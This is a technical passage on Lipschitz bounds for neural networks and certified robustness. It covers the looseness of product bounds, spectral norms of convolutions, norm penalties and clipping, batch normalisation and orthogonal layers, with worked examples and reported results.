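The calculation also has to include batch normalisation, residual connections and attention. Batch normalisation divides each channel by its typical spread and multiplies it by a learned factor. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of factor to spread in any channel, which can be big enough to undo a limit on the weights before it. A residual block adds its input to the output of a branch of layers, so its constant is at most 1 plus that of the branch. If each branch has a constant of 1, sixteen blocks in a row have a bound of 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Standard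 self-attention, the main operation in transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, because its sensitivity grows with the size of the input.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the whole logit vector, and let d be the change in the logits that a perturbation δ causes. The length of d is at most L‖δ‖. The lead of the correct class y over a wrong class j changes by d_y − d_j. For a given length of d, the worst case lowers the correct logit and raises the wrong one by equal amounts, ‖d‖/√2 each, and leaves the other logits alone. The lead then falls by √2 ‖d‖, which is at most √2 L‖δ‖. No perturbation can therefore change the label if

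‖δ‖ < margin / (√2 L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that the right-hand side is the certified radius. Any upper bound on L can replace L in the formula, but a looser bound gives a smaller radius.

The choice of bound can matter a lot, as it does for a network with two inputs, two logits, and layers W₁ = diag(3, 0.5) and W₂ = diag(0.5, 3) with a ReLU between them. Both matrices have spectral norm 3, so the product bound is 9. But the first layer triples x₁ and halves x₂, and the second does the reverse, so the logits are 1.5 ReLU(x₁) and 1.5 ReLU(x₂). The network's true Lipschitz constant is therefore 1.5.

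For the input (1, 0.4), the logits are 1.5 and 0.6, so the margin is 0.9. The product bound certifies a radius of 0.9/(√2 × 9), about 0.07, and the true constant certifies 0.9/(√2 × 1.5), about 0.42. Only the second covers the usual certification radius of 36/255, or about 0.141. No radius larger than the second can be certified for this input, because the two logits are equal at (0.7, 0.7), which is exactly that far away.

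Tsuzuku and colleagues also avoid the factor √2 in a variant that bounds the difference between two logits directly. This bound uses the Lipschitz constant of all layers before the last and the distance between the two classes' weight rows in the last layer. In the example, it increases the radius given by the product bound to 0.099, which is still too small. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) likewise certifies each pair of classes separately and takes the smallest radius.

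A small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee robustness by itself, because scaling the logits scales the constant and the margin by the same factor, as it did for the linear classifier. Dividing W₂ by 10 reduces the example network's constant from 1.5 to 0.15 and its margin from 0.9 to 0.09, so the radius stays at 0.42.

The norms of single layers are even less informative. Multiplying W₁ by 10 and dividing W₂ by 10 changes their spectral norms to 30 and 0.3 but leaves every logit unchanged, because multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 also multiplies its output by 10. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) separates the scale of the weights from their structure for this reason. Limiting L during training can still help, because the network then has to find weights that give a larger margin for the same L instead of just making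 its weights larger.

### Why the product bound is loose

The product bound is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most lines up, after the ReLU, with the direction the next layer stretches most. In the example network, they are at right angles. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, analysed the case where these directions are random and each layer has one singular value far above the rest. With many neurons per layer, each ReLU stage then reduces the achievable stretch by a factor of about π, even with the most favourable choice of active neurons. For five linear layers, this makes the product bound about 100 times too high. Trained layers are not random and usually have several large singular values, so the calculation shows why the bound is loose but not by how much.

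Scaman and Virmaux also trained small networks on two-dimensional data, where a grid search comes close to the true constant. Their SeqLip method considers neighbouring layers together and searches for the choice of active neurons that gives the largest stretch.

| Linear layers | Product bound | SeqLip bound | Largest slope in grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.04 | 21.47 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.87 | 7.1 |
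| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The product bound for the deepest network is more than a thousand times the steepest slope the search found. For AlexNet, the product bound was 36.2 million, which SeqLip reduced to roughly 5.45 million. With the product bound, a margin of 10 certifies an ℓ2 radius of 0.0000002, far below the smallest change an image file can record. Scaman and Virmaux thought the true constant was probably much lower, but they had no way to compute it.

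### Why nobody computes the exact constant

Scaman and Virmaux proved that finding a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even when the network has only one layer of ReLUs between two matrices. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can find it for every network in time polynomial in the network's size.

A network with one output shows where the difficulty lies. Let

f(x) = ReLU(m₁·x) + ReLU(m₂·x) + … + ReLU(mₖ·x),

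where each mᵢ is the list of weights of one neuron. An active neuron adds its mᵢ to the gradient, and an inactive one adds nothing. If every combination of active and inactive neurons occurs for some input, the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector that one can make by adding up some of the mᵢ. Picking the longest ones first does not work in general, because they may cancel each other. With 100 neurons there are about 10³⁰ combinations. The proof takes a problem already known to be NP-hard, maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube, and turns any instance of it into a network of this kind.

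Faster exact algorithms exist, but they are practical only when the input has few dimensions. For n vectors in d dimensions, *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) cites methods that take on the order of n^(d−1) steps, and a CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072. Even approximating the constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard for three-layer ReLU networks, according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025).

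These results concern the worst case over all networks, so they do not rule out good bounds for a particular network, and several methods improve on the product bound. LipSDP, from 2019, uses the fact that a ReLU's output changes by between 0 and 1 times the change in its input. It combines these constraints for all neurons into a single semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices, whose solution is a guaranteed bound. LipMIP uses whole-number variables to represent which neurons are active and is exact for ReLU networks on a bounded region. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) rates both as much stronger than methods that need little computation, but considerably harder to compute. The product bound remains popular because it is fast enough to recompute at every training step.

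### The spectral norm of a convolution

The product bound requires the spectral norm of every layer, which takes some work to compute for a convolution. A convolution is linear, so it has a matrix, but the matrix is enormous. A layer with 3 by 3 filters, 64 input channels and 64 output channels has only 36,864 weights, but its matrix has 65,536 rows and as many columns when the layer is applied to grids of 32 by 32 numbers. Storing the full matrix at 32 bits per entry would take 17 gigabytes.

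The reshaped kernel arranges the weights of the filters in a smaller matrix, with one row per output channel. Its spectral norm is easy to compute, but it measures only the largest stretch from a single patch of the input to a single position in the output. It ignores the overlap between patches in the real layer, where one pixel affects several outputs.

A 3 by 3 filter that averages nine pixels has every weight equal to 1/9. The reshaped kernel is a single row, so its spectral norm is the row's Euclidean length, 1/3. But if the image wraps around at the edges, raising every pixel by the same amount raises every output by that amount, and the layer's true spectral norm is 1. Rescaling the filter so that the reshaped kernel has norm 1 therefore produces a layer that can triple a perturbation, and ten such layers can multiply it by 59,049. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved that the true norm is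 at least the reshaped kernel's norm and at most √n times it, where n depends on how often the patches overlap. Here n is 9, so this filter reaches the maximum factor of 3.

Power iteration finds the true norm without building the large matrix. It starts from a random input v of length 1, computes WᵀWv, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round increases the share of v that lies along the direction W stretches most, so the length of Wv approaches the spectral norm. For a convolution, computing Wv is an ordinary pass through the layer. Scaman and Virmaux observed that WᵀWv is the gradient of ½‖Wv‖², which any deep-learning library can compute.

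Since v has length 1, the length of Wv cannot exceed the spectral norm, so power iteration approaches the norm from below. For W₁ = diag(3, 0.5), starting from equal components, the first two estimates are 2.15 and 2.999. Convergence is much slower when the two largest singular values are close together. A slightly low estimate is harmless in a training penalty, but a certificate based on it may be false.

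Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, give an exact method for computing a convolution's singular values under circular padding, where a filter that runs off the right edge of the grid continues on the left. With this padding, a one-channel convolution scales and shifts a wave of any spatial frequency without changing its frequency. The singular values are therefore the factors by which the convolution scales the waves, and a Fourier transform of the filter gives them all at once.

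With m input and m output channels, each frequency has an m by m matrix describing how the channels mix. The layer's singular values are the singular values of all these matrices taken together. For the 64-channel layer above, the calculation uses 1,024 matrices of 64 rows each instead of one matrix of 65,536 rows. It takes two lines of code in the numerical library NumPy.

Computing these bounds is still slow for deep networks. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) keeps the small matrices but avoids the full calculation of their singular values. It replaces a matrix W by WᵀW, which squares every singular value, and repeats this a few times, so the largest soon far exceeds the others. It then takes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and undoes the squarings by taking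 roots. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so the result is an upper bound after any number of squarings. For diag(3, 0.5), the bounds are 3.04 before any squaring, 3.0006 after one and 3.0000002 after two.

On random matrices with 2,000 rows and 1,000 columns, Gram iteration always converged within 15 steps, while power iteration sometimes needed 5,000. For all the convolutions of VGG16, a network with 16 layers of weights, Gram iteration took 0.1 seconds on one graphics processor and the method of Sedghi and colleagues took 525 seconds. Their product bounds agreed, and both were 14% above a reference for zero padding, which most networks use, so the choice of padding has a small effect. Small errors in single layers have a larger effect because they multiply across layers. A cruder closed-form bound gave a product 30 billion times the reference for ResNet18, and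 overestimating each of 18 layers by less than a factor of 4 is enough to produce an error that large.

Later work removed some of these restrictions. Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024) extended Gram iteration to zero padding in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*. In *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024) found a bound that takes the same amount of computation whatever the size of the image. They treat the filters as a four-dimensional array, compute the array's spectral norm, and multiply it by the square root of the number of positions in the filter. For 3 by 3 filters, the result is at most three times the true norm, and for the averaging filter it is exact. However, the array's spectral norm is a maximum, and the iterative search for it can get stuck at a smaller value,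 so the method is better suited to training than to certificates. Grishina and colleagues recommend restarting the search several times.

### Global and local constants

The Lipschitz constant discussed so far is global, so it covers all pairs of inputs, including pairs that look nothing like pictures. A certificate for one picture only needs a local constant, which is the largest factor by which the network stretches distances within a chosen region, usually a ball around the picture whose radius is the perturbation budget. The local constant can be much smaller than the global one because many ReLUs don't switch between active and inactive within the ball.

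Suppose the second layer of the example network is diag(0.5, 30) instead. The logits are then 1.5 ReLU(x₁) and 15 ReLU(x₂), and the global constant is 15. At the input (1, −0.5), the margin is 1.5 and the global constant certifies a radius of only 0.07. Within 0.5 of this input, however, the second ReLU outputs zero, so the local constant is 1.5. The formula gives a radius of 0.71 with the local constant, but that constant holds only within 0.5 of the input, so the certified radius is 0.5. The nearest point where the label changes is 0.60 away.

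A global constant takes one calculation per network, whereas a local one takes a new calculation for every image and radius. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) reduces the computing time by splitting LipSDP's large optimization problem into a chain of small ones, one per layer, so the time grows linearly with the number of layers. The method also calculates which slopes each neuron can have in the region and uses them in the next layer's problem. As the region shrinks, the guaranteed bound approaches the stretch at the region's centre. The CLEVER score, by contrast, estimates a local constant without guaranteeing a bound.

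How much a local constant helps depends on where the looseness comes from. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured this on a small convolutional network for 28-by-28-pixel images. After ordinary training, their layer-by-layer bound was 39.9 times the steepest slope they found anywhere. That slope was only 1.13 times the steepest one near a typical image, and an attack succeeded at 1.82 times the radius that the local slope implied. The search may have missed steeper slopes, so the 39.9 could be too high, but most of the looseness clearly came from combining the layers. Switching from a global to a local constant would have gained little unless the method also tracked how the layers interact.

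The median certified radius of this network was 0.012. Tsuzuku and colleagues then trained the same architecture with a loss that penalizes margins that are small relative to the bound. The three factors fell to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15, and the median certified radius rose to 1.02. This is larger than 0.97, the median distance at which the attack had changed the label on the ordinary network.

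## Penalising or clipping layer norms during training

Lowering the spectral norm of any layer lowers the product bound, and a training program can reduce each norm directly. For each weight matrix W, the program uses power iteration to find the spectral norm σ₁, the input direction v₁ that W stretches most, and the output direction u₁ to which W maps v₁. The matrix σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ is the part of W that acts on v₁, so the program can shrink it without changing the other singular values. The methods below differ mainly in what they do to those other values.

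### Four ways to hold a norm down

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, added a penalty to the training loss,

(λ/2) × (sum over all layers of σ₁²).

The penalty's gradient for one layer is λσ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, so each training step slightly lowers the largest singular value, σ₁, in addition to the usual update. With Yoshida and Miyato's λ of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, a norm of 3 falls to 2.997 in one step, and to about 1.1 after a thousand steps if the loss gradient does not raise it again. The penalty sets no fixed limit on the norm. Weight decay penalises the squares of all singular values, and Yoshida and Miyato argue that shrinking every direction may destroy useful information about the input.

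Because the weights change little between steps, power iteration can start from the previous step's v₁, and one round per step was enough. For convolutions, Yoshida and Miyato used the norm of the reshaped kernel, which can be a third of the layer's true norm for 3 by 3 filters. They wanted better accuracy on new, unperturbed images, and their results show that a mild penalty on layer norms need not reduce it. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the clean accuracy of a VGG network from 89.8% to 90.4% with batches of 64 images, and from 85.8% to 88.5% with batches of 4,096.

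Spectral normalisation divides a layer's weight matrix W by its largest singular value σ₁, which sets the spectral norm to 1 if the estimate of σ₁ is exact. Miyato and colleagues introduced it in 2018 for networks that generate images. It needs no more computation than the penalty, but it divides every singular value by σ₁, including those that were already small.

The method of *Parseval Networks* pushes all singular values towards 1, from above and from below. Its penalty is proportional to ‖WWᵀ − I‖², which is zero when the rows of W have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. After every ordinary update, the program takes one step down this penalty,

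W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW,

which changes each singular value σ to (1 + β)σ − βσ³. For large fully connected layers the matrix products are expensive, so the program can apply the step to a random subset of rows. With a tenth of the rows, the work falls by a factor of about 100. Parseval networks also replace the sums in residual blocks by weighted averages, so that the blocks do not double the Lipschitz constant. Miyato and colleagues objected that forcing all singular values towards 1 limits what a layer can encode in them.

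Clipping lowers every singular value above a limit c to c and leaves the rest alone. For the largest one, the step is

W ← W − (σ₁ − c)u₁v₁ᵀ,

and the program repeats it for the next largest until none exceeds c. The table shows what one step of each method does to the matrix diag(3, 0.5), with λ = 0.01, a learning rate η of 0.1, β = 0.01 and c = 1.

| Method | New weights | 3 becomes | 0.5 becomes | Extra computation |
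|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm penalty | W − ηλσ₁u₁v₁ᵀ | 2.997 | 0.5 | One round of power iteration |
| Spectral normalisation | W/σ₁ | 1 | 0.167 | One round of power iteration |
| Parseval step | (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW | 2.76 | 0.504 | Two matrix products |
| Clipping | W − (σ₁ − c)u₁v₁ᵀ | 1 | 0.5 | Power iteration for each value above c |

Clipping is harder for convolutions. One can compute all the singular values with a Fourier transform and lower the large ones, but the resulting matrix is usually not a convolution with a filter of the same size. In *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram (2024) proved that the singular values of a convolution cannot all be set independently. For example, with one input channel and circular padding, all but at most two occur in pairs. Their method, FastClip, adjusts the filter weights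 by gradient steps, so the layer remains a convolution. It updates σ₁ and v₁ at every training step and clips once every 100 steps.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) change all the singular values of a weight matrix W at once by replacing W with W − αWWᵀW, which turns each singular value σ into σ − ασ³. Their "spectral soft cap" makes this replacement, then applies the same formula to the result with a plus sign instead of the minus. With α = 0.05, it lowers a singular value of 3 to 1.87 but one of 0.5 only to 0.4998. They combine the cap with Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known maximum spectral norm, so they can calculate how large α must be to keep the layer under its limit.

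### Penalising the slope at the training images

Limits on single layers take no account of how the layers combine. The Jacobian penalty does, because it acts on the matrix J(x) of derivatives of all logits with respect to all pixel values. For CIFAR-10 this matrix has 10 rows and 3,072 columns. The penalty is

λ × (average over training images x of ‖J(x)‖²),

where the norm is the Frobenius norm. A training step computes J(x) for the images in the batch and moves the weights in the direction that shrinks it. In the example network with layers diag(3, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 3), J at the input (1, 0.4) is diag(1.5, 1.5). A spectral penalty would push hard on both layers, while the Jacobian penalty responds only to the stretch that remains.

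Yoshida and Miyato left this penalty out of their experiments because differentiating the Jacobian J with respect to the weights takes too much computation. Computing J row by row takes one backward pass for every logit. In 2019 Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida reduced the computation with random projections. If r is a random unit vector in the space of the ten logits, then 10‖rᵀJ‖² equals ‖J‖² on average, and one backward pass gives rᵀJ.

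Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, avoid derivatives with respect to the pixels altogether. For every training image x they draw a noisy copy y and penalise

max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L²‖x − y‖²),

where φ(x) is the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final classification step. The penalty is zero if the network stretches the distance between x and y by at most L. It takes one more forward pass per batch, whereas adversarial training needs several forward and backward passes to find each perturbation.

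Neither penalty guarantees a bound on the network's slope, because both measure it only at the training images and in a few random directions. A network can have a small slope at every training image and a large one a short distance away, as can happen with gradient masking.

### Batch normalisation can restore the lost gain

Many networks follow each convolution with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel according to its spread. Dividing all the weights of a convolution by 10 also divides the spread of its outputs by 10, so the normalised outputs stay practically the same. Spectral normalisation of such a convolution therefore hardly changes the network's function. Clipping does change it, because it alters the ratios between the singular values, but batch normalisation can still offset much of the reduction in scale.

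Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues observed this compensation in a two-layer network trained on MNIST. As they lowered the limit on the convolution's norm, the norm of the batch normalisation layer rose, and the joint norm of the two layers fell only slightly. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with all convolutions clipped to 1, some convolutions and their batch normalisation layers still had a joint norm far above 1.

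They tried three remedies: limiting batch normalisation separately, limiting each convolution jointly with the batch normalisation after it, and removing batch normalisation. The table gives accuracies in per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The same figures appear in Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's doctoral thesis, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025). The attacks are 50-step PGD and Carlini–Wagner. None of the networks had adversarial training.

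| Version of the network | Clean | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 94.77 | 22.15 | 13.85 |
| Spectral normalisation | 94.82 | 23.48 | 16.68 |
| FastClip | 95.28 | 24.48 | 24.31 |
| FastClip, joint limit with batch normalisation | 94.63 | 25.02 | 33.77 |
| FastClip, separate limit on batch normalisation | 90.59 | 25.97 | 41.50 |
| Spectral normalisation, separate limit on batch normalisation | 85.91 | 17.63 | 49.94 |
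| FastClip, no batch normalisation | 92.08 | 41.37 | 56.28 |

Clipping the convolutions alone adds 2.3 points of accuracy under PGD and slightly improves clean accuracy. Limiting batch normalisation separately as well raises the gain under PGD to 3.8 points, but lowers clean accuracy to 4.2 points below that of the unlimited network. Limiting the two jointly achieves nearly the same robustness under PGD and lowers clean accuracy by only 0.1 points. The separate limit is probably stricter than necessary, since the product of the two norms is a loose bound on the norm of the combined layers.

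Limiting batch normalisation seems to help far more under the Carlini–Wagner attack, but those scores are hard to trust. The attack balances success against the size of the change to the image, using a weighting constant that was 0.02 for the networks with limits on batch normalisation. If that constant stayed fixed, shrinking the logits would make the attack fail more often without moving the nearest adversarial example further away, and limits on norms tend to shrink logits. Spectral normalisation with a separate limit on batch normalisation raised accuracy under Carlini–Wagner to 49.94%, but accuracy under PGD fell to 17.63%, below that of the network without limits. If the robustness were real, PGD, which has a fixed budget, would be expected to show some of the same improvement.

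The PGD budget was 0.02 for the networks with limits on batch normalisation, with no norm stated, and no budget is given for the other networks. Comparing all the rows therefore assumes that the attack stayed the same. If the norm is ℓ∞ and pixel values run from 0 to 1, the budget is about 5/255, and an ordinary CIFAR-10 network normally keeps almost no accuracy under 50 steps of PGD at that size. The unlimited network kept 22.15%, which suggests a weaker test, so the figures are more useful for comparing the methods than for judging how robust any of them is.

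The only large gain under PGD came from removing batch normalisation, which added 19 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points. Clipping probably contributes to that gain. In further experiments on ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny found that individual networks became more robust as the clipping limit fell. But batch normalisation can't always be removed, as networks with the more complex DLA architecture did not learn at all without it under the default settings. With the joint limit, DLA had 95.02% clean accuracy and 25.93% under PGD, compared with 94.82% and 21.67% without limits.

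Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's thesis also reports that lowering the clipping limit made adversarial examples created for one network more likely to fool another network clipped in the same way. Clipping therefore helps an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks, less than the results for single networks would suggest.

### Combining norm limits with adversarial training

Norm limits can be combined with adversarial training. *Parseval Networks* reported in 2017 that the combination seemed more robust than either method alone. In 2018, Farnia, Zhang and Tse combined spectral normalisation with adversarial training to reduce overfitting, since adversarially trained networks are often much more robust on their training images than on new ones. For convolutions, they ran power iteration on the layer itself, which avoids the error introduced by reshaping the kernel, but they still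 rescaled all the singular values.

These results are mainly of historical interest, because they predate AutoAttack and training recipes have improved a great deal since. They do suggest a more modest use for norm limits, as a regulariser that helps robustness carry over to new images while adversarial training supplies most of it.

### Recent tests without adversarial training

Newhouse and colleagues compared two small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, each with a clean accuracy of about 45%. The network trained with Muon and the soft cap had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, while the one trained with weight decay and the more common optimiser AdamW had a bound of 7,618.8. These bounds use root-mean-square lengths and, with 3,072 inputs and 10 logits, correspond to about 0.87 and 435 in the ordinary ℓ2 norm. They attacked both networks on 2,000 test images with ℓ2 perturbations of increasing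 size. The network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy under larger perturbations, but they show this only as curves and don't give exact robust accuracies.

This is a better test than most because the networks have equal clean accuracy, so the more robust one did not gain its robustness by losing accuracy. But the networks also used different optimisers, so the soft cap may not explain all of the difference in robustness. Their accuracy of 45% is also so far below the 94.77% of an ordinary ResNet-18 that the result is little evidence of how much accuracy a good classifier would lose. A larger comparison used small CIFAR-10 networks trained with Muon. Those with spectral normalisation or either of two forms of capping came within 1 percentage point of the clean accuracy of those with weight decay, and had lower Lipschitz bounds.

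The loss of accuracy was much larger for a language model with 145 million parameters. With a Lipschitz bound of 10, it predicted 21.2% of the next tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for the ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. Language modelling is a different task from image classification, but the result shows how fast a product of norms can grow in a deep network even when the norm of every layer is limited.

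Khan and colleagues tested their penalty with several kinds of final classification step. The most robust was usually a prototype classifier, which compares the network's output with one learned example image per class and chooses the nearest. On MNIST, the penalty raised this classifier's accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.20 from almost zero to about 53%, and its clean accuracy from 97.82% to 98.09%. The penalty takes little compute, but 53% is still low. The certified MNIST model in Croce and Hein's comparison kept 93.96% under AutoAttack at the larger budget of 0.3.

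On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered the prototype classifier's clean accuracy from 79.18% to 76.49%. It improved accuracy under 20-step PGD, which Khan and colleagues plot for ℓ∞ budgets up to 17/255. But the average ℓ2 distance that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed was 0.194 both with and without the penalty. Khan and colleagues did not use AutoAttack and gave each attack only one random start, so the gain under PGD may shrink in a stronger test.

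In their measurements, the clean accuracy lost to such a penalty varied with its weight and the dataset. At the chosen strength, 95% of the sampled CIFAR-10 pairs still broke the limit on stretching. Raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 100 reduced that share from 100% to 40%, but clean accuracy fell from 78.12% to 67.00%. On Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, the same change reduced clean accuracy from 76.36% to 30.69%. Part of this loss may come from slower training, since all networks were trained for 50 passes through the data.

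Khan and colleagues also report that their early experiments mistakenly included the Lipschitz penalty in the loss that the attack was designed to raise. The attack was therefore directed partly at a term that has no effect on the label, which made the network look much more robust than it was.

### What ReLU networks with limited norms can express

In 2018 Huster and colleagues objected that limiting the norm of every layer restricts a ReLU network more than limiting its Lipschitz constant does. Their example was the absolute value |x|. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, but no ReLU network whose layers all have spectral norm at most 1 can compute it.

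The reason is that |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. The network can produce such a slope only if every layer preserves the full length of a small change in x, so no ReLU may block any part of that change. Each neuron in the first layer has the same weight on x for every input, so every neuron with a nonzero weight must be active for both negative and positive x. This makes the first layer's output a linear function of x plus a constant. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the whole network computes a straight line.

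Without limits on its layer norms, a ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its two layers have weights (1, −1) and (1, 1), each with a norm of √2, so the product bound is 2. Dividing both layers by √2 satisfies the limits, but the network then computes only |x|/2.

If |x| is part of a margin, the rescaling leaves the true robustness unchanged, but the product bound certifies a radius half as large as it could be. The objection therefore matters most for certificates. It is weaker against a mild penalty, which lets a norm rise to √2 where necessary, although each such layer increases the product bound.

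In 2019 Anil, Lucas and Grosse replied that the problem comes from the ReLU, which discards part of the signal, and not from the limits on the norms. An activation that sorts its inputs in pairs discards nothing. It turns x/√2 and −x/√2 into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, which a final layer with norm 1 can combine into |x|.

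## Building networks from layers that cannot amplify

If no layer of a network can amplify a change in its input, neither can the whole network. The product bound is then 1 at any depth, and the certified radius is the margin divided by √2. One forward pass gives both the label and the certificate. A correctly classified image needs a margin of only 0.2 to be certified at the usual radius of 36/255.

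Without a limit on how much a network can amplify changes to its input, a large margin does not show that a prediction is robust. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compared two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network's prediction was certified for perturbations up to about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

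The certificate is valid only if the limit holds exactly, which a penalty on layer norms does not ensure. Most of the designs below therefore build the limit into the formula for the layer, so the weights satisfy it however the network is trained. This is hard to do without making the network a poor classifier.

### Signals and gradients that fade with depth

A layer that cannot amplify its input may still shrink it, and shrinkage compounds across layers just as amplification does. For example, spectral normalisation turns the matrix diag(3, 0.5) into diag(1, 0.167). Ten such layers in a row leave the input's first coordinate unchanged but divide the second by about 60 million, so the network can hardly use the second to tell classes apart.

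Training suffers in the same way. Let J be a layer's matrix of derivatives and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient with respect to its inputs is Jᵀg, and for a 1-Lipschitz layer

‖Jᵀg‖ ≤ ‖g‖.

If each of 20 layers passes on 80% of the gradient's length, about 1% of it reaches the first layer. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, call this gradient norm attenuation. It also weakens the robustness guarantee, because the certified radius is calculated as if the margin fell as fast as the limit allows. If the network's real slope is much smaller, the certified radius is well below the true distance to the nearest adversarial example.

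An orthogonal layer has no such losses, because all its singular values are 1. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, proved that requiring orthogonality does not limit what a network can compute if its layers all have norm at most 1 and its single output has a slope of exactly 1 almost everywhere. In such a network, one can replace every weight matrix with a matrix whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function.

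It is less clear how much strict orthogonality matters in practice. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence of vanishing gradients in three kinds of layer that can shrink their input. A likely reason, offered by Hu and colleagues, is that such layers become nearly orthogonal during training.

### Activations that discard nothing

Orthogonal weights are of limited use if the next operation blocks part of the signal, as a ReLU does with negative numbers. For example, ReLU networks with limited layer norms cannot compute the absolute value. Anil and colleagues proved a more general result about activations that treat each number separately and never decrease, such as the ReLU and the sigmoid. If a network uses these activations, all its layer norms are at most 1, and its slope is 1 almost everywhere, then it must be linear.

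The effect also appeared on MNIST, in two networks trained with orthogonal weights and an allowed Lipschitz constant of 10. The ReLU network reached only about 8, while the one with a sorting activation came much closer to 10. With tight limits, up to about 10% of the ReLU neurons were active on every training image, so those neurons added no nonlinearity.

GroupSort is an activation function that divides a layer's outputs into small groups and sorts each group. Sorting only changes the order of the numbers, so neither the signal nor the gradient loses any length. With groups of two, GroupSort is called MaxMin or MinMax, and it turns (1, 3) into (3, 1).

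Taking an absolute value between two rotations does the same job. Rotating (1, 3) by 45 degrees gives (−1.41, 2.83), taking the absolute value of the first number gives (1.41, 2.83), and rotating back gives (3, 1).

Anil and colleagues compared the activations on cone-shaped functions with slope 1, scoring each out of 1. With 512 inputs and seven layers, ReLU networks scored 0.49, MaxMin networks 0.88, and networks that sort each whole layer 1.00. They also proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function. The proof applies to networks whose weights have bounded row sums, not bounded spectral norms, and Brau and colleagues caution that the result does not carry over directly to the ℓ2 case.

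ReLU remains usable in networks with residual connections. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) shows that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs can also approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output. The residual connection carries the part of the signal that the ReLU blocks, so even a single neuron can compute x − 2 ReLU(x), which equals −|x|.

### Formulas for orthogonal layers

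Weights would normally stop being orthogonal after the first step of gradient descent. The usual solution is to train unconstrained parameters and compute the orthogonal weights from them with a fixed formula.

Anil and colleagues started with any matrix and repeated the Parseval step with β = 0.5, which turns each singular value σ into 1.5σ − 0.5σ³. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. They repeated it two or three times at every training step and 15 or more times at the end.

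The Cayley transform needs no repetition. It uses a skew-symmetric matrix A, one for which Aᵀ = −A. Any square matrix B provides one, since B − Bᵀ is always skew-symmetric. The matrix

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

is then orthogonal. Suppose the free numbers in B are (0.3, 0.9) in the first row and (0.4, −0.2) in the second. The calculation goes as follows:

- A = B − Bᵀ has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0).
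- I − A has rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1).
- (I + A)⁻¹ has rows (0.8, −0.4) and (0.4, 0.8).
- Q, the product of the last two, has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6).

The two columns of Q have length 1 and are perpendicular, so Q is a rotation, here by 53 degrees. It turns the perturbation (0.1, 0) into (0.06, 0.08), which still has length 0.1. If training raises the 0.9 in B to 1.4, the rotation grows to 90 degrees, but no change to B can make Q stretch a vector.

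However, the transform cannot produce any orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1. This excludes every mirror reflection, as well as the half-turn, which would require infinitely large entries in A.

*Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (Trockman and Kolter, 2021) extended the method to convolutions with circular padding. A Fourier transform turns such a convolution into small matrices, one per spatial frequency, and the convolution is orthogonal if all of these matrices are. The paper therefore applies the formula to each matrix, so every training step needs one matrix inversion per frequency, or 1,024 for a 32 by 32 grid. The method does not work directly for convolutions that move several pixels at a time, since these have no inverse.

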